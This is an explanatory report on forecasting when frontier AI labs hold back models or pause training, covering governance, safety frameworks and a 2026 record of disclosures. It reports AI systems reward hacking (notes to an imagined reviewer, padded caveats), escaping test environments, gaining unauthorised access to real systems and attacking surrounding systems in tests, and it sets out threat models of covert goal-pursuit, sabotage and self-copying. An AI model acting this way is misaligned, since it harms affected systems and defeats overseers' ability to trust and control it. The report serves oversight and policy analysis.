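# Forecasting secret release and pause decisions by the leaders of frontier AI labs

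## Which decisions are at issue and what it means to forecast them

Frontier labs are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. When a lab has a new model, a few executives decide, mostly in private, whether to release it to the public, share it only with chosen partners or limit it to staff, and whether to continue training it. Forecasting such a decision means estimating its probability from outside the company, before the company announces anything.

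In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic told the news site Axios that the companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones (Mills, 2026, *AI employees sound alarm*). They said staff were arguing over whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies for good, and some over whether to train new ones at all. The sources were anonymous, but some of the evidence was already public. An Anthropic mathematician had just used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic's said that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". A government that wants to prepare for such models has to predict decisions that executives may not have made yet.

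### Four decisions

External deployment means making a model available to people outside the company that built it. A restricted release makes the model available only to selected outside organisations. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), in which Anthropic reports its tests, partners who maintain important software got access for security work, but the general public did not.

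Internal deployment is harder to define, and researchers disagree about what it covers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for systems available exclusively to the organisation that developed them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) rejects the word "exclusively" and includes any model that does privileged work inside a lab, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. The wider definition is better for forecasting, because under the narrow one internal deployment ends on launch day, even though staff may keep using the model with permissions no customer has. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) likewise includes public models that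 staff run with fewer safety filters or broader access.

On this reading, internal deployment is usually a stage before release. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, points out that a company's exclusive use of a model can be temporary or last for the model's whole life. Executives are therefore often deciding how long to keep a model internal, and never releasing it is the extreme case.

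A training pause is a deliberate halt or delay of some or all of a model's training. In pre-training, the first and largest part, a model learns from a huge body of data. In reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage, the developer rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Liu (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* ("Hitting the brakes"), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that in August 2026 OpenAI stopped RL for two weeks on its newest models meant for deployment and kept its largest planned RL run on hold after that. A forecast that a lab "will pause training" is nearly meaningless unless the forecaster specifies which part of training will pause and for how long.

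The four decisions also differ in what an outsider can see at the time. A public launch is visible to everyone, and it leads to customer complaints, researchers' tests, press coverage and comparisons by competitors, whatever the company discloses. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) contrasts these market signals with internal deployment, which produces none of them, so outsiders learn only what the company discloses. A restricted release falls in between, since the partners know about it but may be under contract not to talk.

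A pause is, if anything, harder to detect. The products on sale don't change, and a lab that has halted a training run looks much like a lab whose next product is late. Even an announcement doesn't fully resolve the uncertainty. Online commenters whom Liu cites suspected that "paused for safety" might become a respectable way to explain a training run that had gone badly, and outsiders have little means of distinguishing a real safety pause from a failed run.

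### Why internal use matters before any release

In January 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing a product just before sale, as car makers do, is not enough for powerful AI, because a model can cause harm before it has any customers. Thieves can steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Employees can misuse it. The model itself, working as an agent with access to company systems, can pursue goals nobody gave it, sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere. If staff have been using the model for months, tests just before launch come too late to address these risks. Theft is also the hardest of these harms to undo, and it remains possible for as long as the company keeps the weights, even if it stops using the model.

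Stix and colleagues, most of them at the safety research organisation Apollo Research, describe two longer chains of events. In the first, a lab uses a model that covertly pursues its own aims to help build the next generation of models. The model does much of the research, including research meant to catch such models, and gains resources without anyone noticing. In the second, the model does what the company wants. It automates the work of the company's researchers, who are its scarcest labour, so the leading company pulls further ahead and gains a degree of power that no government anticipated. The company's interest in staying ahead also gives it a reason to cut back external deployment, because selling its best model would help its competitors.

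In 2025 these were mostly arguments, and Stix and colleagues conceded that no public evidence showed how carefully labs were checking their internal systems. METR granted that testing before release prevents many harms and that secrecy gives a model some protection from theft. There is also a sensible case for deploying a model internally first because, as Kwon and Casper note, the company controls the setting and the users are employees rather than anonymous outsiders.

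Later events support part of the case. Anthropic worried that an early version of Mythos Preview could damage the company's own infrastructure, so for the first time it held a 24-hour alignment review, a check for unintended behaviour, before giving staff wide access. The model's system card nonetheless describes problematic actions by early internal versions. In July 2026 a safety test of OpenAI models turned into a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mills attributes the attack to unreleased models, and no customer was involved. The scenario of a lab quietly accumulating power is still a projection.

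The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that a model too poorly controlled for public release is even more dangerous when it builds its own successor. His argument is persuasive for risks from the model's own behavior but weaker for risks from misuse by users. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general sale mainly because attackers could have used its hacking skills, and keeping a model away from attackers does reduce that risk.

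### Secrets and mysteries

Intelligence analysts distinguish secrets from mysteries, and the distinction fits this problem well. Joseph Nye, a former chair of the National Intelligence Council, which is responsible for the US government's joint intelligence estimates, explained it to a federal commission in January 1996. In Nye's (1996) *Testimony of Joseph Nye*, a secret is something one can steal, such as the size of the warhead on a Soviet SS-20 missile. The answer to a mystery cannot be stolen, because the people who would have to know it do not know it either. Nye's example was whether Boris Yeltsin would still be in power in Russia a year later, because "Yeltsin doesn't know the answer to that."

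Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the same council, distinguished puzzles from mysteries in Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles* (2007). A puzzle has an answer, which a missing piece of information may supply. The answer to a mystery depends on the future interaction of many factors, so an analyst can only frame it by working out which factors matter, how they have combined before and how they might combine next. Treverton thought that US intelligence had gone wrong on Iraq partly by treating Saddam Hussein's weapons as a technical puzzle. Asking whether Saddam feared local enemies more than Washington, and might therefore boast of weapons he lacked, would have turned attention to his thinking.

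A lab's decision is a mystery until the executives make it. Once they have made it and told nobody outside, it is a secret, which a leak or an inspection can expose. Anthropic's system card describes a fairly clear example. Staff got an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, testing then showed a leap in hacking ability, and because of those findings the company decided to give the model only to a few partners. If that order is right, a spy who copied every file at Anthropic on 24 February would have found training results and perhaps some draft plans, but not the release decision, because nobody had made it yet.

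This limits how accurate forecasts can be, but forecasters still have evidence to use. Executives lean one way or another before they decide, and some of the conditions that will influence them (test results, money, a competitor's launch) are already facts, whether secret or public. Most frontier labs also publish a safety framework, a set of rules linking measured dangerous capabilities to required safeguards or halts. In principle, someone who knew both the rule and the test score could predict the outcome. That method would have failed for Mythos Preview, since the decision to withhold the model did not follow from the framework's requirements, as Anthropic states in a footnote.

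Nye argued that good analysis of mysteries relies heavily on open sources, and that an agency that values only stolen information may have several good details without understanding how they fit together. The balance varies by subject. Nye guessed that 90 percent of the useful material on North Korea might be clandestine, compared with 10 percent on the environment. His lesson also applies to frontier labs, which fall somewhere in between because they publish a lot about their testing and very little about their deliberations.

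### Measuring a forecast

Forecasters can't be certain of a decision before it is made, so their forecasts have to be probabilities. Treverton compares the method to that of a doctor, who starts from a patient's history, forms a rough probability of disease, orders tests and revises that probability.

Forecasting starts with the base rate, which is how often an event happens in comparable cases, before considering any special evidence. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic had published a system card without making the model generally available, so a count of its earlier system cards would have given restricted release a base rate of zero. A forecast of zero would have been unreasonable. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction, adds one imaginary case of each kind to the count. After ten general releases in a row, for example, it gives the next model a 1/12 chance,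 or about 8 percent, of being the exception. A more serious problem is that public records omit models that labs use internally and never mention, so they understate how often labs keep models to themselves.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of twenty events a 70 percent chance, about fourteen should happen. Chance alone will often change that number to twelve or sixteen, and there are few frontier releases in a year. It can therefore take a long time to show that a forecaster of lab decisions is badly calibrated.

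The Brier score of a single forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all their forecasts, and lower is better. A 70 percent forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome matters because simpler scoring rules reward forecasters for overstating their confidence. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) gives the example of an analyst in spring 2012 who thinks it 60 percent likely that Bashar al-Assad will still rule Syria at the end of the year. If she earns a point for each correct prediction, she declares that Assad will stay and expects 0.6 points. If her score is instead the probability she gave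 to the actual outcome, she expects 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points for reporting 60 percent, but 0.6 for claiming certainty. Under the Brier score, she does better by being honest, with an expected penalty of 0.24 for reporting 60 percent and 0.40 for claiming certainty.

That 0.24 is barely better than the 0.25 from always guessing 50 percent, even though the analyst's probability is exactly right. When a decision could go either way, a mediocre score may be the best anyone could do, and the fair comparison is with a forecaster who used only the base rate. Friedman and Zeckhauser also warn that analysts who try to get as many predictions right as possible neglect unlikely events with large consequences. A 10 percent chance that a lab is about to start using a dangerous model internally would be well worth reporting, even though the lab probably won't.

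An accurate forecast is of limited use if it comes late. Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the event. If Anthropic had told a regulator about Mythos Preview when its 24-hour review began, the regulator would have had about one day of lead time before widespread internal use. The public had no lead time. Its disclosure lag, the time between a decision and outsiders learning of it, was 42 days, from the start of internal use on 24 February to the system card of 7 April. Patel adds that a lag of fixed length becomes more serious as AI progress speeds up, because labs can do more in the same six weeks.

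### Whether, when and in what form

Suppose someone had forecast in early March 2026 that Anthropic had a 90 percent chance of releasing its next model by the end of April. On 7 April, some partners had the model but the public did not, so it was unclear whether the forecast was right. The forecast combined three questions that require different evidence.

Whether a lab will release a model at all depends on its motives and on what it finds in testing, and informed people disagree about what labs will do. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked AI researchers what labs would do with models that could do AI research. Of the 20 who answered clearly, half expected labs to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. Those who expected secrecy pointed to the head start in research; the pressures against secrecy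 were revenue, leaks and a culture of boasting. The sample is small, but the split is a reason not to infer the next decision from past ones, almost all of which concerned models that could do much less of a researcher's job.

The record of how long labs hold models before launch is uneven. Delaney and colleagues recount that OpenAI held GPT-4 for about six months. METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its launch, though OpenAI's own staff may have had it for longer. A forecaster who knows only that a release is coming can therefore only give a window of months. Narrowing that window takes evidence about how far along the testing and launch preparations are.

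The form of a release depends most on what kind of danger the lab has found. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists options that may suit different levels of risk, including gradual release, gated access and hosted access, in which users reach a model on the company's servers without getting a copy. One researcher interviewed for the study of AI researchers' views expected that the lab would keep its strongest model and sell cheaper ones trained on the strongest model's outputs. Outsiders would then see a launch even though the lab had not released its most important model.

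## Who decides inside the labs, and on what grounds

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), gives the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, every final decision to deploy a model or hold it back, including how much remaining risk to accept. Other people supply evidence and advice, and the board can reverse the decision.

### From test results to a decision

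OpenAI staff first run a model through automated tests that approximate a dangerous ability, such as troubleshooting the steps of making a biological weapon, and compare its scores with levels they set in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the scores are inconclusive, the group can ask for a closer study, for example by outside experts.

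A model counts as High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It counts as Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical one needs them during development. Until OpenAI has specified those safeguards for a Critical model, its rule is to "halt further development".

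After staff describe the planned safeguards in a further report, the advisory group recommends release, more testing or different conditions. The chief executive can reject that advice or decide without it. Company leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. Someone who obtained the group's recommendation would therefore have good evidence about the coming decision, but the chief executive might not have made it yet.

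Staff far below the top leadership can start smaller pauses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) described a monitoring system that alerts staff when a model in training or testing seems to have violated a critical security boundary. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Such a pause could begin and end before anyone outside the company heard of it.

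Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. They approve a Risk Report and any plans for deployment or development that follow from it, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who can appoint directors and have no financial stake in Anthropic. The board and the trust must also approve the report only when the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already create.

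Risk Reports come out every three to six months, not with each model, so the approval of one is weak evidence about a particular launch. One useful deadline in the policy requires Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. But Anthropic makes that determination itself, and staff may have been using the model for some time by then.

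Other labs are vaguer about who decides. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development and provisions for accountability among the features labs' policies share, but those provisions can amount to little more than a committee. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* leaves the decision to release a model with critical capabilities to an unspecified corporate governance body, and gives several internal councils as examples. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of the same month refers to a leadership team. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 relies on "risk owners", staff responsible for particular risks.

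At Meta and xAI, ownership is a better guide to who decides. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026. Neither board is likely to stop a launch that its founder wants.

### What boards have known and done

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, one of its directors at the time, said on *The TED AI Show* podcast in May 2024 that nobody had told the board in advance and that its members learned of the launch on Twitter. A forecaster with a source on the board would therefore have had no warning. The omission may have been innocent, since OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a modest research preview and had already made similar models available. But that would mean executives decided on their own what was important enough to tell the board, and misjudged how important ChatGPT would be.

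On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and within five days Altman was back with a mostly new board. Someone who knew everything about OpenAI's models and finances would not have predicted the dismissal, because it depended on what four people thought of Altman's honesty. His return was easier to foresee for anyone who considered how the staff and Microsoft could respond.

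*Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, a law review article that takes this episode as its starting point, discusses a mandatory board committee on security and safety for AI startups. OpenAI set one up in May 2024. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed OpenAI to restructure as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, on conditions that strengthened the committee. According to the Delaware statement, carried in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds would permit it. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that, within a year, the committee's chair and at least one other nonprofit director must be people who do not sit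 on the company's own board.

The Delaware statement and OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) also require directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the original restructuring plan, counts 20 concessions in the two agreements and calls this one the most important.

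The committee had four members when the agreements took effect, so a handful of people now hold a legal veto over OpenAI's launches. The employee revolt over Altman's firing in 2023 is a reason to doubt that they would use it against a determined chief executive. But delaying one model is a much smaller step than firing Altman, so employees would have less reason to revolt, and some might even welcome the delay.

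### How far the written rules bind

The labs write their own rules and revise them often, so an outsider can't assume that today's rules will apply to the next model. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions of its rules between February and May 2026. Across the labs, changes since early 2025 have both tightened and loosened the rules.

| Date | Lab | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Replaces a ban on releasing models above "medium" risk with a requirement for adequate safeguards | Looser |
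| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excludes more kinds of malicious insider from its current security standard | Looser |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Extends its safety reviews to some large-scale internal deployments | Tighter |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Accepts a safety committee with power to halt releases that the thresholds would permit | Tighter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its implied promise to pause; introduces Risk Reports that cover some internal models | Looser on pausing, tighter on disclosure |
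| April 2026 | Anthropic | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of Risk Reports | Tighter |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Guarantees full Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | Looser |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training | Tighter |

Anthropic's February revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy matters most for predicting pauses. Williams and Freund compare it with the earlier policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic had described the earlier policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, language the new version omits. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. It also argued that the old rule gave it a reason not to admit that a model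 had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many readers thought. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from 2024, allowed it to do so if a competitor was approaching one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, although readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accuses the company of giving up on hard commitments, but would rather it admit this openly than quietly break them later.

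Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so the revision should change a forecast less than the new wording suggests. They worry that the revision removed a reputational deterrent. Deploying a model in breach of a public promise would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulators, but a report that admits high risk and justifies going ahead will probably attract less scrutiny.

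Anthropic's current policy still commits it to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own safeguards fall short of theirs. Both conditions depend on what Anthropic believes about competitors' unreleased models, so an outsider who knew everything about Anthropic's own tests still couldn't tell whether the commitment applied. Anthropic also states that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, but this doesn't help a forecaster predict when it would.

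On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later its revised policy abolished that threshold and kept only a much higher one. Staff got their first access to Mythos Preview the same day. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the rule to suit the model, since the threshold may simply have become unworkable. But forecasters should expect a lab to reconsider a threshold as its models get close to it, which is when forecasters would most like to rely on it.

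OpenAI's framework has had a similar history. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had promised not to release any model above "medium risk". The April 2025 version dropped that label and let OpenAI release High models with adequate safeguards. This changed less in practice than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards. The new version also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. To do so, OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the competitor and judge that overall risk won't meaningfully increase.

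OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In August 2026 it was still promising a revision when tests suggested that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached that level. The existing rule had some force. It committed OpenAI to pausing development at Critical (Fortune, 2026), and the company did pause part of Astra's training. But other Astra work continued under stricter security, so the rule was a better guide to whether OpenAI would slow down than to how much work it would stop. A lab's reputation for caution was a poor guide to whether it would pause. As Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out, Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious company, yet it had just said that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report.

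### Pressures outside the framework

OpenAI and Anthropic both have rules that take competitors' behaviour into account. Forecasters can easily see competitors' launches but have much more trouble learning what executives believe about a competitor's next model, even though a rumour about that model could influence a launch date as much as a real product.

Security incidents often become public, but their influence on a decision is hard to measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, reports that OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks before the Astra announcement. OpenAI later told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", referring to the July attack. Yet in its own account of the pause, OpenAI listed that attack first of two developments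 that had "added urgency". Outsiders knew about the attack but couldn't tell whether OpenAI would have paused without it.

Outsiders can see some of the government pressure on labs. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, an August 2026 article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, describes lawmakers stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill after incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Bills and hearings are public, but an official could also ask a lab privately to delay a model.

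Outsiders can count data centres and chip orders, but they can't see how a lab divides its chips between customers, research and safety work. Safety work's share is no longer small. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and it acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its stricter security.

Money can be a reason to release a model or to withhold it. An early release brings in revenue sooner, and a stock-market listing, which Anthropic completed in the autumn of 2026, adds investors who expect growth. Employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. However, a lab that sells its best model gives up some of its head start in research, and Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, expect that loss to grow as models approach human-level performance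 at technical tasks. At some point the advantage of exclusive use may exceed the lost revenue. Published figures help outsiders estimate the lost revenue, but executives have good reason to keep their estimates of the advantage private.

Labs also have reasons to reveal or conceal a decision after making it. Listed companies have to tell investors about material risks. Laws in California and the European Union require frontier labs to publish safety frameworks, and in the *Frontier Governance Framework* it wrote to comply with them, OpenAI promises to publish and justify material changes within 30 days. But announcing a powerful internal model alerts potential thieves to its existence and shows competitors what is possible.

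Antitrust law gives lab leaders another reason to stay silent. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Even if the suit fails, company lawyers have a reason to present any pause as an independent decision, including one that executives made partly because they expected other labs to follow. A lab's stated reasons for a pause are therefore weaker evidence of why it paused.

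Much of the hidden information exists in writing, including test scores, the advisory group's recommendations and computing budgets, so an inspector could ask for it or an employee could leak it. A chief executive's tolerance for risk is harder to find out. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but gives no number for how much is sufficient, and Anthropic's commitments to delay depend on whether there is a "strong argument" for safety. Two executives could read the same report and reach opposite decisions, and one who has never faced the choice may not know what they would do.

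## Models held back and training paused in 2026: what outsiders knew and when

Between April and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed four sets of decisions to hold back a model or pause part of its training. Outsiders had little usable warning of any of them, and two of the pauses were mostly over before the public heard about them. The companies' posts include enough dates and durations to roughly estimate how long each decision stayed private.

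### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic chose to restrict Claude Mythos Preview at some point in the 42 days between the model's first internal use and the announcement on 7 April, so it could have made the decision hours or weeks before the public learned of it.

In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause or delay new models, as Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported. This was the clearest official signal, but a forecaster who took it to mean that the company would stop holding models back would have been wrong within two months.

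The day after the announcement, the AI researcher Bau (2026) called the restriction a pause, made while coding agents were bringing in large and growing revenue. Bau expected Wall Street and the national security establishment to press for a quick end to it. A comparable model went on general sale on 9 June, 63 days after the restriction, when Anthropic (2026) released a new model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5, which runs without safeguards against hacking, went to partners. A forecast in April that "Mythos" would be on general sale by midsummer would have been right only about the class of model, because Mythos Preview itself did not go on general sale by then.

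The Dutch blogger Vonk (2026) mentions in passing, in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, that the US government had Fable 5 pulled in June. If that is right, an outside party reversed the release within weeks of launch, though by the end of August Anthropic was writing about customers using the model again.

Other decisions from the same months stayed private much longer. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that in February it had discarded three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning. Staff had seen signs of reward hacking, in which a model collects its reward without doing the task. The model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a version that predated these habits, and it changed the tasks.

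In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its RL environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for about a month. Its engineers had been producing environments faster than the company could vet them. During the freeze, staff flagged faults in more than 10 percent of the environments in use and reinstated those only after repairing them. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Customers might have noticed the drop in new features, but it could have had many other causes.

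In its April risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes and wrote that it would need to accelerate its work on reducing risk. A careful reader could have taken this as a sign that a slowdown was more likely, but the admission was equally consistent with Anthropic hiring more security staff and training at full speed.

### OpenAI's two pauses

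Immediately after the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a limited, more secure way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work piece by piece. The two-week RL pause also followed the attack. OpenAI disclosed all this on 18 August and described the RL pause in the past tense. If the pause had ended by then, it began no later than 4 August, at least 14 days before OpenAI disclosed it.

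OpenAI had meanwhile announced a different pause almost at once. On 7 August, the company wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. The test results behind that conclusion were only a few days old. OpenAI was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the news first, the same day.

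The 7 August post was the quickest disclosure of the year, but it did not mention the RL pause, which had started by then and may already have finished. Constantin wrote at the time that this might be the first time a leading lab had slowed down because of what its own AI could do, which was reasonable given what the public knew.

Outsiders also learned of the restart four days late, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September that the company had resumed its largest RL run on 28 August. OpenAI now rated Astra as Critical outright and judged its safeguards good enough for release. In one test, staff gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead of solving them. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none. Results like these would have been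 good evidence that a release was near, but OpenAI published them only after it had decided.

OpenAI told Axios that the broadly available version was coming soon but declined to be more specific (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra that autumn, and by 17 November the independent tester Artificial Analysis was ranking its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The public launch therefore came at least 25 days after the first announcement of a slowdown, and the slowdown did not become a long suspension.

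### Anthropic's pause after its own incidents

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models being tested without their usual safeguards had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models could reach the internet because of a mistake in an outside testing environment. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests.

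On 14 August, as Axios reported, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report and maintained that it did not need to pause. In a post on 31 August, it disclosed that after the incidents it had paused training of unreleased models in higher-risk RL environments "for several weeks". It had also stopped outside hacking tests of those models and briefly stopped its own. Most RL had resumed by the time of the post, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending manual review or better monitoring.

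If "several" means at least three, the RL pause had started by about 10 August. Anthropic described these measures as changes it had made over the past month, so the pause was very probably under way on the day the company argued that no pause was needed.

Strictly speaking, the two positions are compatible. The August argument concerned whether the models' growing capabilities called for a halt. Anthropic told Axios that the pause was meant to give it time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). But an outsider trying to estimate whether Anthropic had paused any training would have taken the August statement as evidence that it had not, and been misled.

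The size of the pause was also easy to misread. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described it as a pause in the training of unreleased models. Anthropic itself described pausing only the riskier environments used in one stage of that training. The forecast "Anthropic will pause training its next model" could therefore have been scored as correct under Nolan's description but incorrect under Anthropic's.

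The same August report included Anthropic's decision to keep Model 2 inside the company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's statement that it does "not currently have plans to release this model externally". The word "currently" leaves room for a release soon afterwards. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in capability. Forecasters cannot use a published score that has reached its ceiling to predict what executives will do with the next model.

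### The November delay

Anthropic's next pause became public on 30 November, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off pre-training its next model. No incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the key paragraph. Anthropic had "recently decided" that the next generation would need a higher standard of alignment and security than the company then had. It moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and Amodei wrote that the delay could be extended if progress was unsatisfactory.

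The lag is hard to estimate because "recently" could mean a few days or several weeks. Anthropic's shares had begun trading on 19 November, and it is unclear from Amodei's wording whether the company made the decision before or after that.

News coverage conflated several decisions. In passages quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), the essay also disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that catch misuse. Separately, it had delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. Amodei did not give a length for either delay. Johnson nevertheless applies the six weeks to the public release, and Nolan's (2026) headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also describes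 a pause on release. Postponing pre-training does delay the eventual launch, but the model in question did not exist yet.

Amodei also announced that after training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to improve later models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company calls this an experiment. The wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants legislators to consider. This is the only decision in the record that outsiders learned of as a rule for future conduct, but they would still have trouble checking it because they can't see when training ends and the wait begins.

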